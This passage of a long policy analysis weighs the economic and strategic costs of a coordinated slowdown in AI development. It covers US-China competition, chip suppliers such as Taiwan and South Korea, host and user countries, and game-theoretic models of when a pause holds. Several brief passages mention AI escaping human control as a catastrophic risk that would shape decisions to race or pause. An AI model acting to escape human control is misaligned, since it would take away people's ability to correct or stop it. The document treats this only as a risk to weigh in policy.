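In the explosive case, the same slowdown would reduce the ratio from 1.53 to about 1.25. Both countries would still be growing very fast, but they would give up far more. The assumption that America gains more is also weakest in this case, since explosive growth needs robots and factories as well as models. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025), which simulates the two economies, estimates that China installs about 52 percent of the world's new industrial robots each year. If China's *a* were 20 points and America's 12, the ratio would rise by about 22 percent instead of falling by 18.

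### Why China could lose more than the United States

For China to lose nine-tenths of its gain while the United States loses half, Chinese companies would have to lose access to American advances as well as slow their own research. In an earlier example based on Gan's model, China gains 10 points of capability a month, 8 from American advances and 2 from its own research. If it halved its own research and better security at American laboratories stopped all the copying, China would gain only 1 point a month, nine-tenths less. Its growth from better models would also fall by nine-tenths if growth keeps pace with capability.

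China's reliance on American advances would not by itself make it lose more ground than the United States. Suppose both countries halve their own research but China can still copy. Its progress would gradually slow toward the new American pace of 5 points a month as the gap closed, averaging about 5.5 over five years. China would then lose 45 percent of its gain, slightly less than the United States, and the American-to-Chinese ratio would fall by about 1.2 percent. A follower that copies freely ends up moving at the leader's speed, and it would fall below that speed only if something else cut its access to ideas or chips.

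The same reasoning makes a unilateral American slowdown look less damaging. In the table, China is assumed to lose nothing if only the United States slows. But in the example, China would lose about 44 percent of its gain because it would have less to copy, so the ratio would fall by about 1.2 percent instead of 2.5 percent. This holds only while China's own research is slower than the slowed American program. If it were faster, China would overtake the United States and keep its own pace.

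The 80 percent share from copying is only an assumption. Anthropic evidently thinks the true share is large. In July the company called for tighter export controls and said Chinese rivals were closing the gap quickly through unauthorized distillation, according to *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026). Abiri gives more weight to improvements in computational efficiency, which let competitors reach the frontier with far fewer resources. To the extent that Chinese laboratories find such improvements themselves, better American security would do little to slow them.

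The terms of a deal would therefore affect the ratio as much as the size of the slowdown would. Plan A would make the leading laboratories publish nearly all their research, which would reduce China's loss. Amodei's combination of slower development and tighter chip controls would increase that loss.

This may be why each government rejects a slowdown on the ground that it would help the other. President Trump said in September that slowing down would let China catch up rapidly, and that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. China's foreign ministry called the proposal fearmongering. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) attributes that response partly to fierce opposition to American containment of China's economy. Trump and Beijing can't both be right about the same slowdown, because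 the ratio can't move both ways at once, but they could be describing different ones. Trump's objection fits a slowdown that restricts only American companies, and Beijing's fits one that also cuts China off from American technology.

### Comparing positions when AGI arrives

The test compares the two countries on the same date, but many arguments about whom delay favors are about how strong each country will be when a particular level of AI arrives. Suppose a slowdown postpones AGI from 2030 to 2040. During those ten years, China might build a better chip industry, its workforce would shrink, and both economies would grow for reasons other than AI. That other growth cancels out of the test, but it affects how strong each country is when AGI arrives. If it is 2 percentage points a year faster in China throughout the decade, American output relative to China's will be about 18 percent lower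 when AGI arrives in 2040 than it would have been in 2030.

Amodei and his critics disagree partly because they have different delays in mind. Amodei thinks coordinated pacing could gain a year or two without giving up the American lead. Scher and colleagues, who want a halt that might last decades, accept that their treaty would give up that lead. Both could be correct, since advantages that would last two years might be gone after twenty.

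### What China could do with more time

When models improve slowly, how companies and armies use them matters more. In his Astral Codex Ten essay on safety rules, Scott Alexander thinks these applications are where China is most likely to dominate. He describes a Chinese plan, which some observers call "fast follow", to accept models one or two years behind America's for about a decade while catching up in chips. Meanwhile, China would put its models into humanoid robots, drones and missile targeting systems faster than the United States.

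A slowdown would suit that plan, because a model China had built into its factories and weapons would stay close to the frontier for longer. The plan looks worst if AI is about to improve explosively. As Alexander points out, an advantage in drones would matter much less if American models became superintelligent while Chinese ones were still approaching that level.

Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) points out that China can pair its cheap open-weight models with its existing position in wireless networks and device manufacturing. If frontier models improved more slowly, customers would have less reason to pay extra for an American one.

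Dean Ball, who worked on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, writes in Hyperdimensional's *The Bitter Lessons* that a company can spend months adapting today's models to an industrial task, only to find that the next generation does it without any adaptation. A slowdown would make that work less likely to go to waste, and China would gain more from this than the United States if its companies put more effort into adoption. Ball also thinks China may soon overtake the United States in robot software. He calls that a very serious problem for America, which he thinks is already behind in many other areas of robotics.

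The benefit to China is easy to exaggerate. China will have its factories whether or not AI slows down, so the benefit is only the additional use it could make of a slower frontier. Ball considers both Chinese fast-following on benchmarks and the geopolitical value of giving models away overrated. Levite and Platias, in their CFIR essay, treat continuing to find new advantages as the real test of a great power, and more time doesn't guarantee that China will do so.

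### How long China would need to catch up in chips

The chip shortage is the weakness that China could most plausibly fix during a long slowdown. Chan testified to Congress that China was trying to bring nearly every major part of the semiconductor supply chain home. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race*, a summary of a discussion between Chan and two other analysts, adds that Chinese policymakers now have an incentive to push harder for a self-reliant supply chain.

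Writing in late 2025, Alexander reports that China expects to need ten years to catch up, which would mean about 2035. The estimate is weak evidence, since he says his account of the race comes mostly from personal conversations, but it gives a rough scale. A slowdown from 2027 to 2029 would end while China was still short of chips. One from 2029 to 2040, as in Plan A, would continue for several years after the shortage ended. Alexander thinks current safety rules would barely affect the race, but he says the worry about China would become relevant if much stronger rules arrived just as China solved its chip problem.

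More time would not close the gap by itself, because the United States would also be adding chips. China would have to add them at a faster rate:

compute ratio after T years = starting ratio × ((1 + US growth) / (1 + Chinese growth))^T

Parrack estimates that the ratio of American to Chinese compute is now about nine. If both stocks grew at the same rate, the ratio would stay there however long the slowdown lasted. If American compute grew by 50 percent a year and Chinese compute by 80 percent, the ratio would fall to 3.6 after five years and reach one after about twelve. These growth rates are illustrative, but a slowdown would be worse for the American position if it also discouraged American companies from building data centers, which could happen if expected profits fell.

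### What the United States could do with more time

The United States would enter a slowdown with far more compute than China and more money to add to it. According to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together plan to spend $650 billion in 2026. Alibaba, one of the largest Chinese AI companies, plans to invest just over $53 billion over three years. That is about $18 billion a year, compared with an average of about $160 billion for the four American companies.

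Abiri objects that America's resources have not produced a lasting advantage. The United States attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, compared with $9.3 billion in China, yet Chinese models stayed close behind. This is a good argument against expecting money and chips to create an unbeatable model, but it is weaker when both countries are under the same limit on capability. If their models are equally good, the country with nine times the compute can run up to nine times as many copies, so its AI can do more work. The United States would benefit only if it had enough useful work for those copies.

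Anthropic attributes much of the lead in compute to innovation by American and allied companies, and argues that the main task is to avoid squandering it. Allied export controls would help preserve that lead during a short slowdown. If the slowdown lasted ten years, the United States would have to keep its allies committed to controls that cost their companies sales, while China looked for substitutes.

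Ball favors the United States for a different reason. He thinks American companies are much better at building complex software systems and at the finance and business methods needed to sell them. He compares advanced AI to a new operating system, which people keep using because they know it and because other products work with it. A slowdown could give American companies time to build that loyalty, but it could also give customers time to switch to open Chinese models, which Ball says reduce American profit margins. Which effect would be larger probably depends on how close the open models are to the frontier when the slowdown begins.

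### China's aging population

China's statistics bureau recorded 7.9 million births and 11.3 million deaths in 2025, and the population fell by 3.4 million to about 1.405 billion. About 23 percent of the population is 60 or older. The American population is aging too, but more slowly.

Aging lowers China's growth whether or not AI slows down. Suppose the Chinese workforce shrinks by 0.5 percent a year and labor accounts for 60 percent of the cost of production. Annual growth would then be about 0.3 percentage points lower, leaving output 1.5 percent lower after five years. China loses the same amount in the table when both countries slow by half. The longer AGI is delayed, the fewer workers China would have when it arrives, which favors the United States. China has started to raise its retirement age, which will offset part of the decline.

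Aging could also make a slowdown hurt China more, because AI that can do the work of nurses and machinists is worth more to a country that is short of them. If better models would add 1.2 points a year to China's growth instead of 0.6, and both countries slowed AI development by half, the US-China ratio would rise by about 0.5 percent.

But some of the help China needs may come from models it already has. The Stimson Center reports that hospitals in Beijing use AI for admissions, radiology and nursing care, and that DeepSeek's models have spread to 260 hospitals in nearly every province. It links this adoption to the country's shortage of doctors and aging population. Wider use of those systems would continue to produce growth during a slowdown, but care that requires a capable robot would arrive later.

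A delay of a few years probably favors the United States slightly if China slows too, because China's chip shortage would last throughout. The effect of a delay of ten years or more is much harder to predict. China might no longer need foreign chips by then, but its workforce would be smaller, and small differences in ordinary growth would have added up to more than most of the effects in the table.

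### What the growth test leaves out

The test spreads losses evenly over the years, but investors could react to a slowdown in a day. The American loss of 0.3 to 0.6 percent of GDP implied by Furman's simulation would come mostly in the first year or two, before slower AI progress had done much damage to either economy. China has a smaller stock market relative to its economy, so the ratio would probably fall more at first than the formula implies. Lender failures could make the fall much larger.

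Military surprise could matter more than any of these percentages. A country that secretly kept improving its hacking models might gain an advantage over its rival with little change in its own GDP. The formula would show no loss of power for the rival until damage from an attack reduced the rival's output.

Such a surprise becomes easier as compute grows. If both countries stop improving their models but keep adding chips, the capability gap stays the same but takes less time to close. In Gan's main case, a follower that secretly resumed work at the start of a mutual pause would need 12 months to reach the leader's level. It would need 8.6 months if it waited a year to begin, and 5.7 months if it waited two. A mutual pause could therefore leave relative output almost unchanged while making the leader steadily more vulnerable to cheating.

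The test also leaves out the risk of catastrophe, which could matter more than losing a few percent of output or a small part of a country's lead.

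## Finding the costs to countries that supply, host or only use AI

A slowdown in AI development would affect countries outside the United States through the hardware they sell, the data centers they have built and the models they hope to use, and some of them might gain from it. Taiwan could lose a larger share of its GDP from a 10 percent drop in orders for its AI hardware than the United States would lose from the end of the data center boom, which is 0.3 to 0.6 percent in Furman's simulation.

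### Where the hardware comes from and who buys it

The IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* reports that war in the Middle East is hurting energy importers while demand for AI is helping countries in the technology supply chain. In the first quarter of 2026, growth in the four largest net exporters of AI hardware (Taiwan, South Korea, Thailand and Malaysia) beat the IMF's forecasts by an average of 4.4 percentage points, while growth in the rest of the world fell 0.3 points short, according to Axios' *AI is creating economic winners, says IMF*. BOFIT (2026), a research institute at the Bank of Finland, notes that the 4.4 points are annualized, so these economies produced about 1.1 percent more in the quarter than the IMF had expected.

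Forecast revisions give a rough idea of each country's exposure. Between April and October, the IMF raised its 2026 growth forecast by 5.5 percentage points for Taiwan and 1.4 for South Korea, while its forecast for the United States stayed at 2.3 percent (Dow Jones, *Asia's Uneven Economic Resilience Faces Stress Tests, IMF Says*, 2026). It also raised its forecast for Mexico, another hardware supplier (Lawder, *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook*, 2026).

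In October the IMF calculated that 32 economies account for 95 percent of world growth, down from 54 in April, according to Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026). AI is only part of the reason. The war has also pushed many energy importers and several Gulf oil producers out of the group.

The hardware trade is even more concentrated. IANS's *AI boom splits world economy into winners, losers* (2026) reports an IMF finding that Taiwan and South Korea supply 62 percent of net trade in AI computing hardware. The United States and China took more than 75 percent of net imports in 2025. If American companies cut their orders, Taiwan would have trouble replacing them, since US export controls keep the most advanced chips out of China and no other country buys on that scale.

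### What suppliers could lose

A supplier's loss depends on three quantities:

loss of GDP = x × d × f

Here x is AI-related exports as a share of GDP, d is the share of their value that the country produces itself, and f is the fall in orders. The share d matters because a server exported from Taiwan may contain Korean memory chips and many other imported parts.

Official statistics don't separate AI from other electronics, so x has to be a guess. Darson Chiu, who heads an Asian business confederation, puts Taiwan's exports at about 60 percent of GDP in Chen and LaMattina's *Could an AI Market Correction Threaten Taiwan’s Growth?* Taiwan's finance ministry classed roughly three-quarters of its 2025 exports as electronic components or computing and communications equipment, which would be about 45 percent of GDP. The table assumes half of this is for AI. For South Korea, it uses all chip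 exports in 2025, which the trade ministry put at about $173 billion, or 9 percent of GDP. For the Netherlands, it uses the sales of ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. The domestic shares are also assumptions.

| Supplier | Exports tied to AI, share of GDP | Share produced at home | Loss of GDP if orders fall 10% | Loss of GDP if orders fall 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
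| Taiwan | 22% | 50% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| South Korea | 9% | 70% | 0.6% | 1.9% |
| Netherlands | 3% | 50% | 0.15% | 0.45% |

These figures leave out the help from lower interest rates or a weaker currency, which Furman's model partly includes. They also leave out the spending that exporters' workers and suppliers would cut. Even so, the difference in scale is large.

The Korean figure is probably too low, because chip prices have risen so much since 2025. According to IANS, the IMF attributes the growth of AI hardware trade mainly to prices rather than volumes. A country that sells the same number of chips at twice the price has far more income but no more real GDP. *IMF, 韓 성장률 3.3%로 상향* (김, 2026), a Korean news report, gives the IMF's forecast that South Korea's current-account surplus, roughly the gap between what the country earns abroad and what it pays out, will jump from 6.5 percent of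 GDP in 2025 to 18.8 percent in 2026. The surplus has widened despite expensive oil. If falling chip prices reversed half of the increase, South Korea would lose income worth about 6 percent of GDP, even if it shipped the same number of chips.

South Korea's recovery has not broadly reached households, according to *IMF raises Korea's growth forecast to 3.3%* (Jun, 2026), so a slowdown would first hit company profits, tax revenue and shareholders. Shareholders already took losses on October 13, when the country's main share index fell 5.5 percent during a sell-off of AI stocks, according to *Just 32 countries account for 95% of global economic growth, IMF warns* (Associated Press, 2026).

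Some of the boom will fade even if AI development isn't slowed. The IMF assumes that AI demand will moderate, and it expects Taiwan's growth to fall from 10.7 percent in 2026 to 4.3 percent in 2027. Taiwan's statistics office forecasts 6.04 percent for 2027. An estimate of what a slowdown would cost Taiwan should therefore start from one of these 2027 forecasts, not from 2026 growth.

### Why a limit on compute would hurt suppliers most

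Most of the proposed slowdowns would let compute keep growing, which limits the damage to suppliers. A 60-day wait before researchers use a new model might hardly change how many chips companies buy, but a freeze on the world's stock of AI chips would greatly reduce purchases, since most of today's orders are for expansion.

Suppose the stock of chips grows by half each year and each chip lasts five years. After a freeze, companies would buy chips only to replace the ones they retired. The first chips retired would date from when orders were much smaller, so orders would fall to 20 percent of their previous level in the first year. They would rise to 30 percent in the second year, 44 in the third, 67 in the fourth and 100 in the fifth, when companies replaced the chips they had bought just before the freeze. Suppliers would then face another slump. Keeping old chips running longer would delay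 the recovery.

Companies that make chip-making machines would fare worse still. A chip maker with idle factories has no reason to expand, so ASML and Japanese equipment companies could lose most of their orders for AI chip production even if some of that production continued. The Dutch and Japanese economies are large and varied enough to absorb the loss more easily than Taiwan's could. Japan has gained from the boom too, with exports up by a fifth in September from a year earlier, but South Korea's rose by more than 80 percent, according to 凤凰网's *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026).

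These suppliers would lose further sales if a slowdown came with tighter controls on exports to China, as Amodei proposes. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay that opposes such controls, says they have cost the chip industry hundreds of billions of dollars and drawn Japan and the Netherlands into the dispute against their will. That figure includes American companies' losses, and the essay doesn't show how it was calculated. Dan Katz, the IMF's second-in-command, has suggested that returns on AI investment may matter more to Asia's growth than American chip controls, according to CNA's *Returns on AI investments may matter more for Asia’s growth* (2026).

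### The IMF's scenario of an AI bust

The October edition of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) includes scenarios that depart from its main forecast. In the worst one for AI, the technology disappoints or AI companies earn much less than investors expect. American investment falls, Asian exports suffer, share prices plunge and the dollar weakens. World growth in 2028 would be as much as 1.3 percentage points lower, and both rich and poor countries would lose, according to 凤凰网's report on a *Wall Street Journal* article. The IMF stresses that the scenario is not a forecast and doesn't say how likely it is.

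김 says the damage would spread through weaker demand for technology, less foreign investment in the countries that supply it, and losses for people who own shares abroad. The IMF says in its regional report that a pullback would probably hurt Asia disproportionately.

A mild, deliberate slowdown should cost the world much less than 1.3 points, because demand for existing models would hold up. A sudden freeze on compute could cost suppliers as much as a bust or more, because it would stop expansion even where demand was strong.

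The IMF also warns that an AI system escaping human control, or a devastating cyberattack that used AI, could destroy investors' confidence. A slowdown that made such an event less likely would give suppliers some protection against the bust they fear. In another IMF scenario, AI succeeds but chip makers can't meet demand, which raises inflation and interest rates. A modest slowdown would then cost suppliers very little at first, because it would shorten their waiting lists before it reduced their sales.

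### Taiwan's chips and the risk of war

Many people in Taiwan believe that its dominance in advanced chips helps protect the island from China. On this view, often called the "silicon shield", an attack would cut China off from chips it needs and give the United States a strong reason to intervene.

American export controls have weakened this argument as it applies to China, because a war that destroyed Taiwan's chip factories would now harm American AI more than Chinese AI. China would still lose chips for phones, cars and other products, and a great deal of trade. But a leader who cared mainly about the AI race might see the factories as a target. The Cairo Review essay warns that if Beijing believed American companies were close to AGI on chips made in Taiwan, it might act against the island in ways it would not otherwise consider.

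A slowdown would therefore both weaken and strengthen Taiwan's security. With less demand for AI chips, Taiwan would have less money for defense, and the United States would have somewhat less to lose if China took the island. But China would also have less reason to fear that it was about to fall permanently behind. If the slowdown bound both the United States and China, the second effect would probably be larger, because China's fear depends heavily on AI progress, while Taiwan is also protected by American forces, the difficulty of crossing the strait and the world's need for ordinary chips, which depend on it much less.

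The effect of a long slowdown on Taiwan is harder to judge. TSMC, Taiwan's largest chip maker, is building factories in Arizona, and China is trying to make its own advanced chips. Ten years from now the United States and China may both need Taiwan less, whatever happens to AI.

Taiwan's lost exports can be roughly weighed against a lower risk of war. Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a war would reduce Taiwan's GDP by about 40 percent in the first year. A slowdown that cost Taiwan 1.1 percent of GDP for a year would therefore break even if it lowered the chance of war that year by just under 3 percentage points. If it cost 3.3 percent, the chance would have to fall by about 8 points, which may be more than the whole risk in a normal year. This calculation counts only one year's output and leaves out deaths and the loss of self-government, which most Taiwanese would presumably weigh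 more heavily.

### Countries that host data centers

Gulf states have made some of the largest commitments outside the two leading countries. Abu Dhabi plans a five-gigawatt campus with American partners, and Microsoft has said it will spend $15.2 billion in the United Arab Emirates between 2023 and 2029. In December 2025, a Qatari state company and the investment firm Brookfield announced a $20 billion venture. Nvidia puts the cost of one gigawatt at $50 billion to $60 billion, mostly for chips and related equipment, so the Abu Dhabi campus alone could cost more than $250 billion. But a limit on compute would cost a host only the money it had already spent and could not recover, rather than the full amount announced.

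Suppose a Gulf company has spent $15 billion on buildings and power for a one-gigawatt site but has not yet bought $35 billion of chips. A freeze would leave the site empty, and the company could lose most of its $15 billion, a sum close to 3 percent of the Emirates' annual output. If it had installed the chips a month before the freeze, the freeze might make it richer, because nobody could build competing sites and so rents would rise. Hosts with working data centers may therefore welcome a limit that hosts with half-built ones would oppose.

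The war complicates this for the Gulf. Xinhua reports that the IMF expects Saudi Arabia's economy to shrink by 3.3 percent in 2026 and those of Qatar and Kuwait to shrink by double digits. An AI slowdown would do far less damage to them this year. The losses make it harder to pay for data centers on the original schedule, so some Gulf governments might not mind a delay. But the losses also give them more reason to develop industries other than oil, and a long freeze would take away AI, one of the main options.

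Malaysia both supplies hardware and hosts data centers. In July the IMF kept its 2026 growth forecast for the country at 4.7 percent. *Data centers keep steady Malaysia’s 2026 GDP* (w.media, 2026) attributes this partly to the data center market. By October the forecast was 5.2 percent. Much of the local benefit comes from construction, since a finished data center employs few people and its foreign tenants keep most of the profit. Malaysia also rents to Chinese companies, so it could lose tenants because of the November US rule on their access to advanced chips abroad, even if no government slowed AI development. American companies might rent the space instead, unless they were slowing too.

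Host countries also depend on investors' confidence. Two Australian data center companies suspended plans to sell shares to the public in October, citing volatile markets, according to 凤凰网. An agreement like Plan A, by contrast, could turn a country such as Mongolia into a major host.

### Countries that mainly use AI

A country that adopts AI slowly may lose very little when frontier AI development slows. Suppose the leading country's AI is at level 100 and improves by 10 points a year. Firms in another country use AI at level 70 and also gain 10 points a year as they learn to apply existing models.

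| | Now | In four years, with the frontier at full speed | In four years, with the frontier at half speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading country | 100 | 140 | 120 |
| Country that adopts slowly | 70 | 110 | 110 |
| Gap | 30 | 30 | 10 |

The slower country loses nothing in these four years, and the gap shrinks by two-thirds. It would begin to lose only after catching up with the frontier. This assumes that it keeps adopting AI at the same pace when models stop getting easier to use, which is doubtful in many places. In South Korea, AI use surged when a new model handled Korean much better. The World Bank's *How much will AI affect global growth?* (2026) points out that models trained on English-language data from rich countries can need significant customization elsewhere. Speakers of languages that current models handle badly would have more to lose from a delay than English speakers.

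The effect on Europe depends on whether a slowdown limits models or compute. European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said in November that the EU plans seven AI "gigafactories", large computing centers that would cost about €30 billion in all. That is about a twentieth of what four American companies planned to spend in 2026. If the best models stopped improving but algorithms kept improving at their recent rate, matching those models after two years would take an eighth of the compute it takes now, and Europe's smaller centers could train models near the frontier. A limit on large training runs might forbid this, leaving the gigafactories to run models that others had built. A freeze on each region's compute would be worse for Europe, since it would lock in its small share before the centers were ready.

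India's growth comes mainly from domestic demand and services, according to IANS, so it has little hardware income to lose. But its large software and outsourcing industry sells the kind of office work that better models may soon do. Slowing AI development would protect some of those jobs for a time, but it would also delay tools that could make Indian firms more productive. Kristalina Georgieva, the IMF's managing director, says AI will improve, downgrade or eliminate around 40 percent of jobs worldwide, and the Associated Press quotes her as calling this "a slow moving tsunami". China Daily's *Asia-Pacific urged to ready workers for AI* (2026) reports that the IMF sees skills gaps across the region, and extra time would help only if governments used it to train people.

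Slower AI investment might also make it cheaper for poorer countries to borrow. *IMF Regional Economic Outlook for Asia and Pacific* (Gehrke, 2026), a summary of the IMF's regional report, states that long-term government bond yields in Asia have risen by 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points this year, partly because AI companies are selling so many bonds. With a rise of 0.5 points, a government with debts of 60 percent of GDP would eventually pay an extra 0.3 percent of GDP a year. Heavy borrowing by rich governments explains some of the rise, so slower AI investment would undo only part of it. But for a country where few people use AI, saving even a third of that extra interest could exceed the cost of waiting a year for better models. A disorderly crash would be different, because frightened investors often pull money out of poor countries first.

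The largest possible effects on poor countries are also the hardest to estimate. In *The Invisibility Hypothesis*, Lechuga López and Lara (2026) describe three futures for the Global South, their term for regions with lower incomes, weaker institutions and little control over key technologies. In the best future, AGI gives a remote village the same medical and scientific expertise as a rich city. In the worst, rich regions no longer need poor countries' labor or markets and want little from them except land and minerals. Lechuga López and Lara consider the third future, a deeper version of today's inequality, the most likely.

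Their main concern is that AI will exclude people before it replaces them. If AI systems decide who gets loans, insurance and contracts, they will tend to favor people whose digital records they can check. A street trader with few such records might be refused a loan, earn less, and have even fewer records for the next application. The paper argues this without estimating how many people it would affect. The concern is also a poor reason to slow frontier development, because banks can exclude people in this way with existing models. More time would help countries that used it to give people reliable identification and payment records, as India has done on a huge scale.

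### What middle powers lose if the race continues

Countries that can't build frontier AI would also bear risks if nobody slowed down. In 2025, Alex Amadori, Gabriel Alfour and colleagues modeled the race with a focus on middle powers, which are too weak to compete or to stop either leader on their own. Assuming rapid progress toward systems that would give one country an overwhelming advantage, they expect the race to end with one superpower dominating the world, a war between major powers, or a catastrophic loss of control over AI.

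For a middle power to stay safe, a superpower has to win without starting a devastating war, keep control of its AI, and then respect the independence of countries that can no longer resist it. If each of these had an 80 percent chance once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all three would be about 51 percent. The 80 percent is illustrative, and the model doesn't provide a better figure. Andrea Miotti, one of its authors, leads ControlAI, which campaigns to prevent superintelligence. The argument is also much weaker if AI progress is gradual or nuclear weapons still deter attack, as Fearon expects.

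A US ally that relies on American models for its hospitals, banks and armed forces gives Washington leverage over it, and that leverage probably grows if each new model is harder to replace. If progress at the frontier slowed, cheaper open models would come closer to the best ones, and the ally would have more suppliers to choose from.

The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea supply chipmaking machines and chips, and could slow both leaders by withholding them. This gives them unusual influence over the race for middle powers. But they would be the first to suffer from using it, and Taiwan could hardly risk angering the United States, which it relies on for protection.

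## Finding terms that both leaders would accept and keep

A country that expects to lose ground under a slowdown might still agree to one. Whatever it loses in relative position its rival gains, but both can benefit from a lower risk of disaster and from spending less on the race. In rough terms, a country should accept a deal if:

fall in the risk of disaster × loss from disaster + money saved > lost growth + lost position + cost of inspections

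Suppose a slowdown would cost a country 10 units in lost growth, 5 in lost position and 3 in inspections, and would save it no money. If the country thinks a disaster would be a loss of 1,000, the deal has to lower the probability of one by only 1.8 percentage points to be worth accepting. If it thinks the loss would be 100, the deal has to lower the probability by 18 points. Two governments could therefore agree about every economic cost of a slowdown and still disagree about whether to accept the deal, because they differ on how bad a disaster would be.

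### When a pause is in both countries' interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a game in which two states each choose either to race toward superintelligence or to pause to make it as safe as possible. A state that pauses can still win, because the pause is temporary, but it is more likely to win if it races.

The result depends on four things. The capability gap determines how likely the leader is to win if both states make the same choice. The winner's advantage, W, ranges from 0 (the loser does as well as the winner) to 1 (the winner takes everything). C measures how bad losing control of superintelligence would be, relative to the value of winning safely, so C = 3 means that losing control would be three times as bad as a safe win would be good. Uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence makes even a large lead less reliable.

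A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − W, and a loss of control −C to both states. A state that wins by racing has a 15 percent chance of losing control, while one that pauses and wins has none. A state prefers to pause alongside a pausing rival if:

C ≥ W × q × (1 − e^(−B)) / 0.15 − 1

Here q is the chance that the rival wins if both make the same choice, and B measures how much racing helps. If the rival is racing, the state usually needs a higher C before it will pause. The table uses the paper's formulas with W = 1 and low uncertainty, which makes B = 1.5.

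| Leader's chance of winning if both make the same choice | Both race | Both pause or both race, depending on trust | Only the follower races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| 75% | C below 2.9 | 2.9 to 3.9 | Never | Above 3.9 |
| 90% | C below 1.0 | Never | 1.0 to 3.7 | Above 3.7 |

When a disaster would do little harm, both states race. When it would do somewhat more, evenly matched states have to trust each other, because each will pause only if it expects the other to. If one state is very likely to win, it may prefer to pause even while the other races. The state that is behind then gambles on racing because it has little chance of winning otherwise. Both pause once disaster looks bad enough to outweigh the temptation to race.

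More uncertainty makes a pause easier, because racing has less effect on who wins. If uncertainty doubles, evenly matched states can sustain a pause once C reaches 0.8, and will pause without trusting each other once C reaches 2.2.

The 15 percent risk is a judgment based on surveys. Roussel and colleagues report that median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5 percent, but that 38 to 51 percent of more than 2,700 researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of some catastrophic outcome. Those surveys did not cover the risk a government would run by racing instead of pausing. The risk level also affects speed in the game, since a state that accepts more risk moves faster. With a risk of 5 percent, evenly matched states would need a C of 2.9 instead of 1.6 to sustain a pause.

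The paper argues that governments increasingly fear losing control, citing expert statements, American polls, and the safety institutes that several countries set up in 2023 and 2024. This evidence is better for judging Western opinion than Beijing's. It is also a poor guide to current American policy, since one of the paper's examples is President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025.

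### What unequal dependence would change

The game gives both states the same W and C, so neither can value winning more than the other. Roussel and colleagues leave differing beliefs about the cost of disaster to future work. But each state's threshold depends only on its own payoffs, so the formula also works when W and C differ between the states.

A leader with a 75 percent chance of winning will join a pause if C is at least 0.3, while the follower will join only if C is at least 2.9. If winning matters only 60 percent as much to the follower as to the leader, the follower's threshold falls to 1.3, still well above the leader's. The follower is harder to persuade unless it values winning less than a third as much as the leader does. In this game, being behind is a stronger reason to refuse a pause than having more to gain from winning.

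A country that depends on AI progress also loses something by waiting, and the game leaves out this loss. If the leader's loss from a pause equaled a tenth of the value of a safe win, the leader's threshold would rise from 0.3 to 1.0. The loss would have to reach about 36 percent of that value before the leader became as hard to persuade as a follower that lost nothing by waiting. China could therefore be the more reluctant party even if the United States depends more on AI progress.

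China's fear of losing control may then matter more than America's. If Washington thought C was 5 and Beijing thought it was 2, Beijing would still race. Persuading Beijing that the danger is real, or giving it a better outcome under a pause, would do more than making Washington more worried.

### Why a pause becomes harder to enforce

A deal that both countries want can still fail if either could gain by cheating. In Gan's model of a mutual pause, compute keeps growing, so a secret breach by the follower succeeds sooner and the leader has less time to respond.

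In the main example, keeping the agreement is worth 2.5 to each country and an open race is worth 1.0. A successful secret breach is worth 3.2 to the cheat and leaves the victim with 0.6. If the victim discovers the breach in time, it restarts its own program and both get 1.0. Cheating therefore doesn't pay if the chance of discovery in time is at least:

(3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0) = 32 percent

As the window shrinks, inspectors have less time to reach that 32 percent, so monitoring has to become more intensive. Each country gains 1.5 from the agreement compared with a race, so it will accept a monitoring burden of at most 1.5. In the example, enough monitoring is possible within that limit only if the window is at least 6.89 months.

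| Months since the pause began | Response window in months | Cost of enough monitoring, per country | Will both still pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | No |

The window falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9 and keeps shrinking, so cooperation can't hold after that. Changing the terms or the assumptions moves that date considerably.

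| Change to the main example | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Cannot start |
| The victim needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of every six | 10.9 |
| The leader would win 60 percent of control in an open race, not 50 | 2.9 |
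| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Cannot start |

Matched safety research helps because it makes keeping the agreement more valuable without speeding up a breach. In the example of a 36-month pause with cheaper monitoring, the scheduled restart would come before a breach begun after month 31.8 could succeed, so that month isn't when cooperation fails.

A 32 percent chance of discovery might satisfy an economist but alarm a defense ministry, since a country that cheated would still go undetected 68 percent of the time. Cutting its chance of going undetected to 10 percent would cost each country about 5.2 at the start of the pause, more than three times what it gains from cooperating. The agreement therefore depends on governments calculating as the model assumes.

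Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs as illustrations, not estimates. Gan also assumes that inspectors never raise false alarms, that both governments accept their findings, and that monitoring costs money but reveals no secrets. Yet the political scientists Coe and Vaynman, whom Gan cites, think arms control is rare partly because transparency can endanger the country that permits it. The main example also fixes the leader's opportunity to cheat at 12 months. If that opportunity shrinks too, cooperation might hold only through month 12.4.

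In the game, any overtaking also counts as a decisive loss. But in Gan's own simulation, a leader that waited out all 36 months while the follower cheated would still reach the most advanced level first. In that case, a breach would be decisive only if the follower could exploit its temporary lead, for example through a cyberattack.

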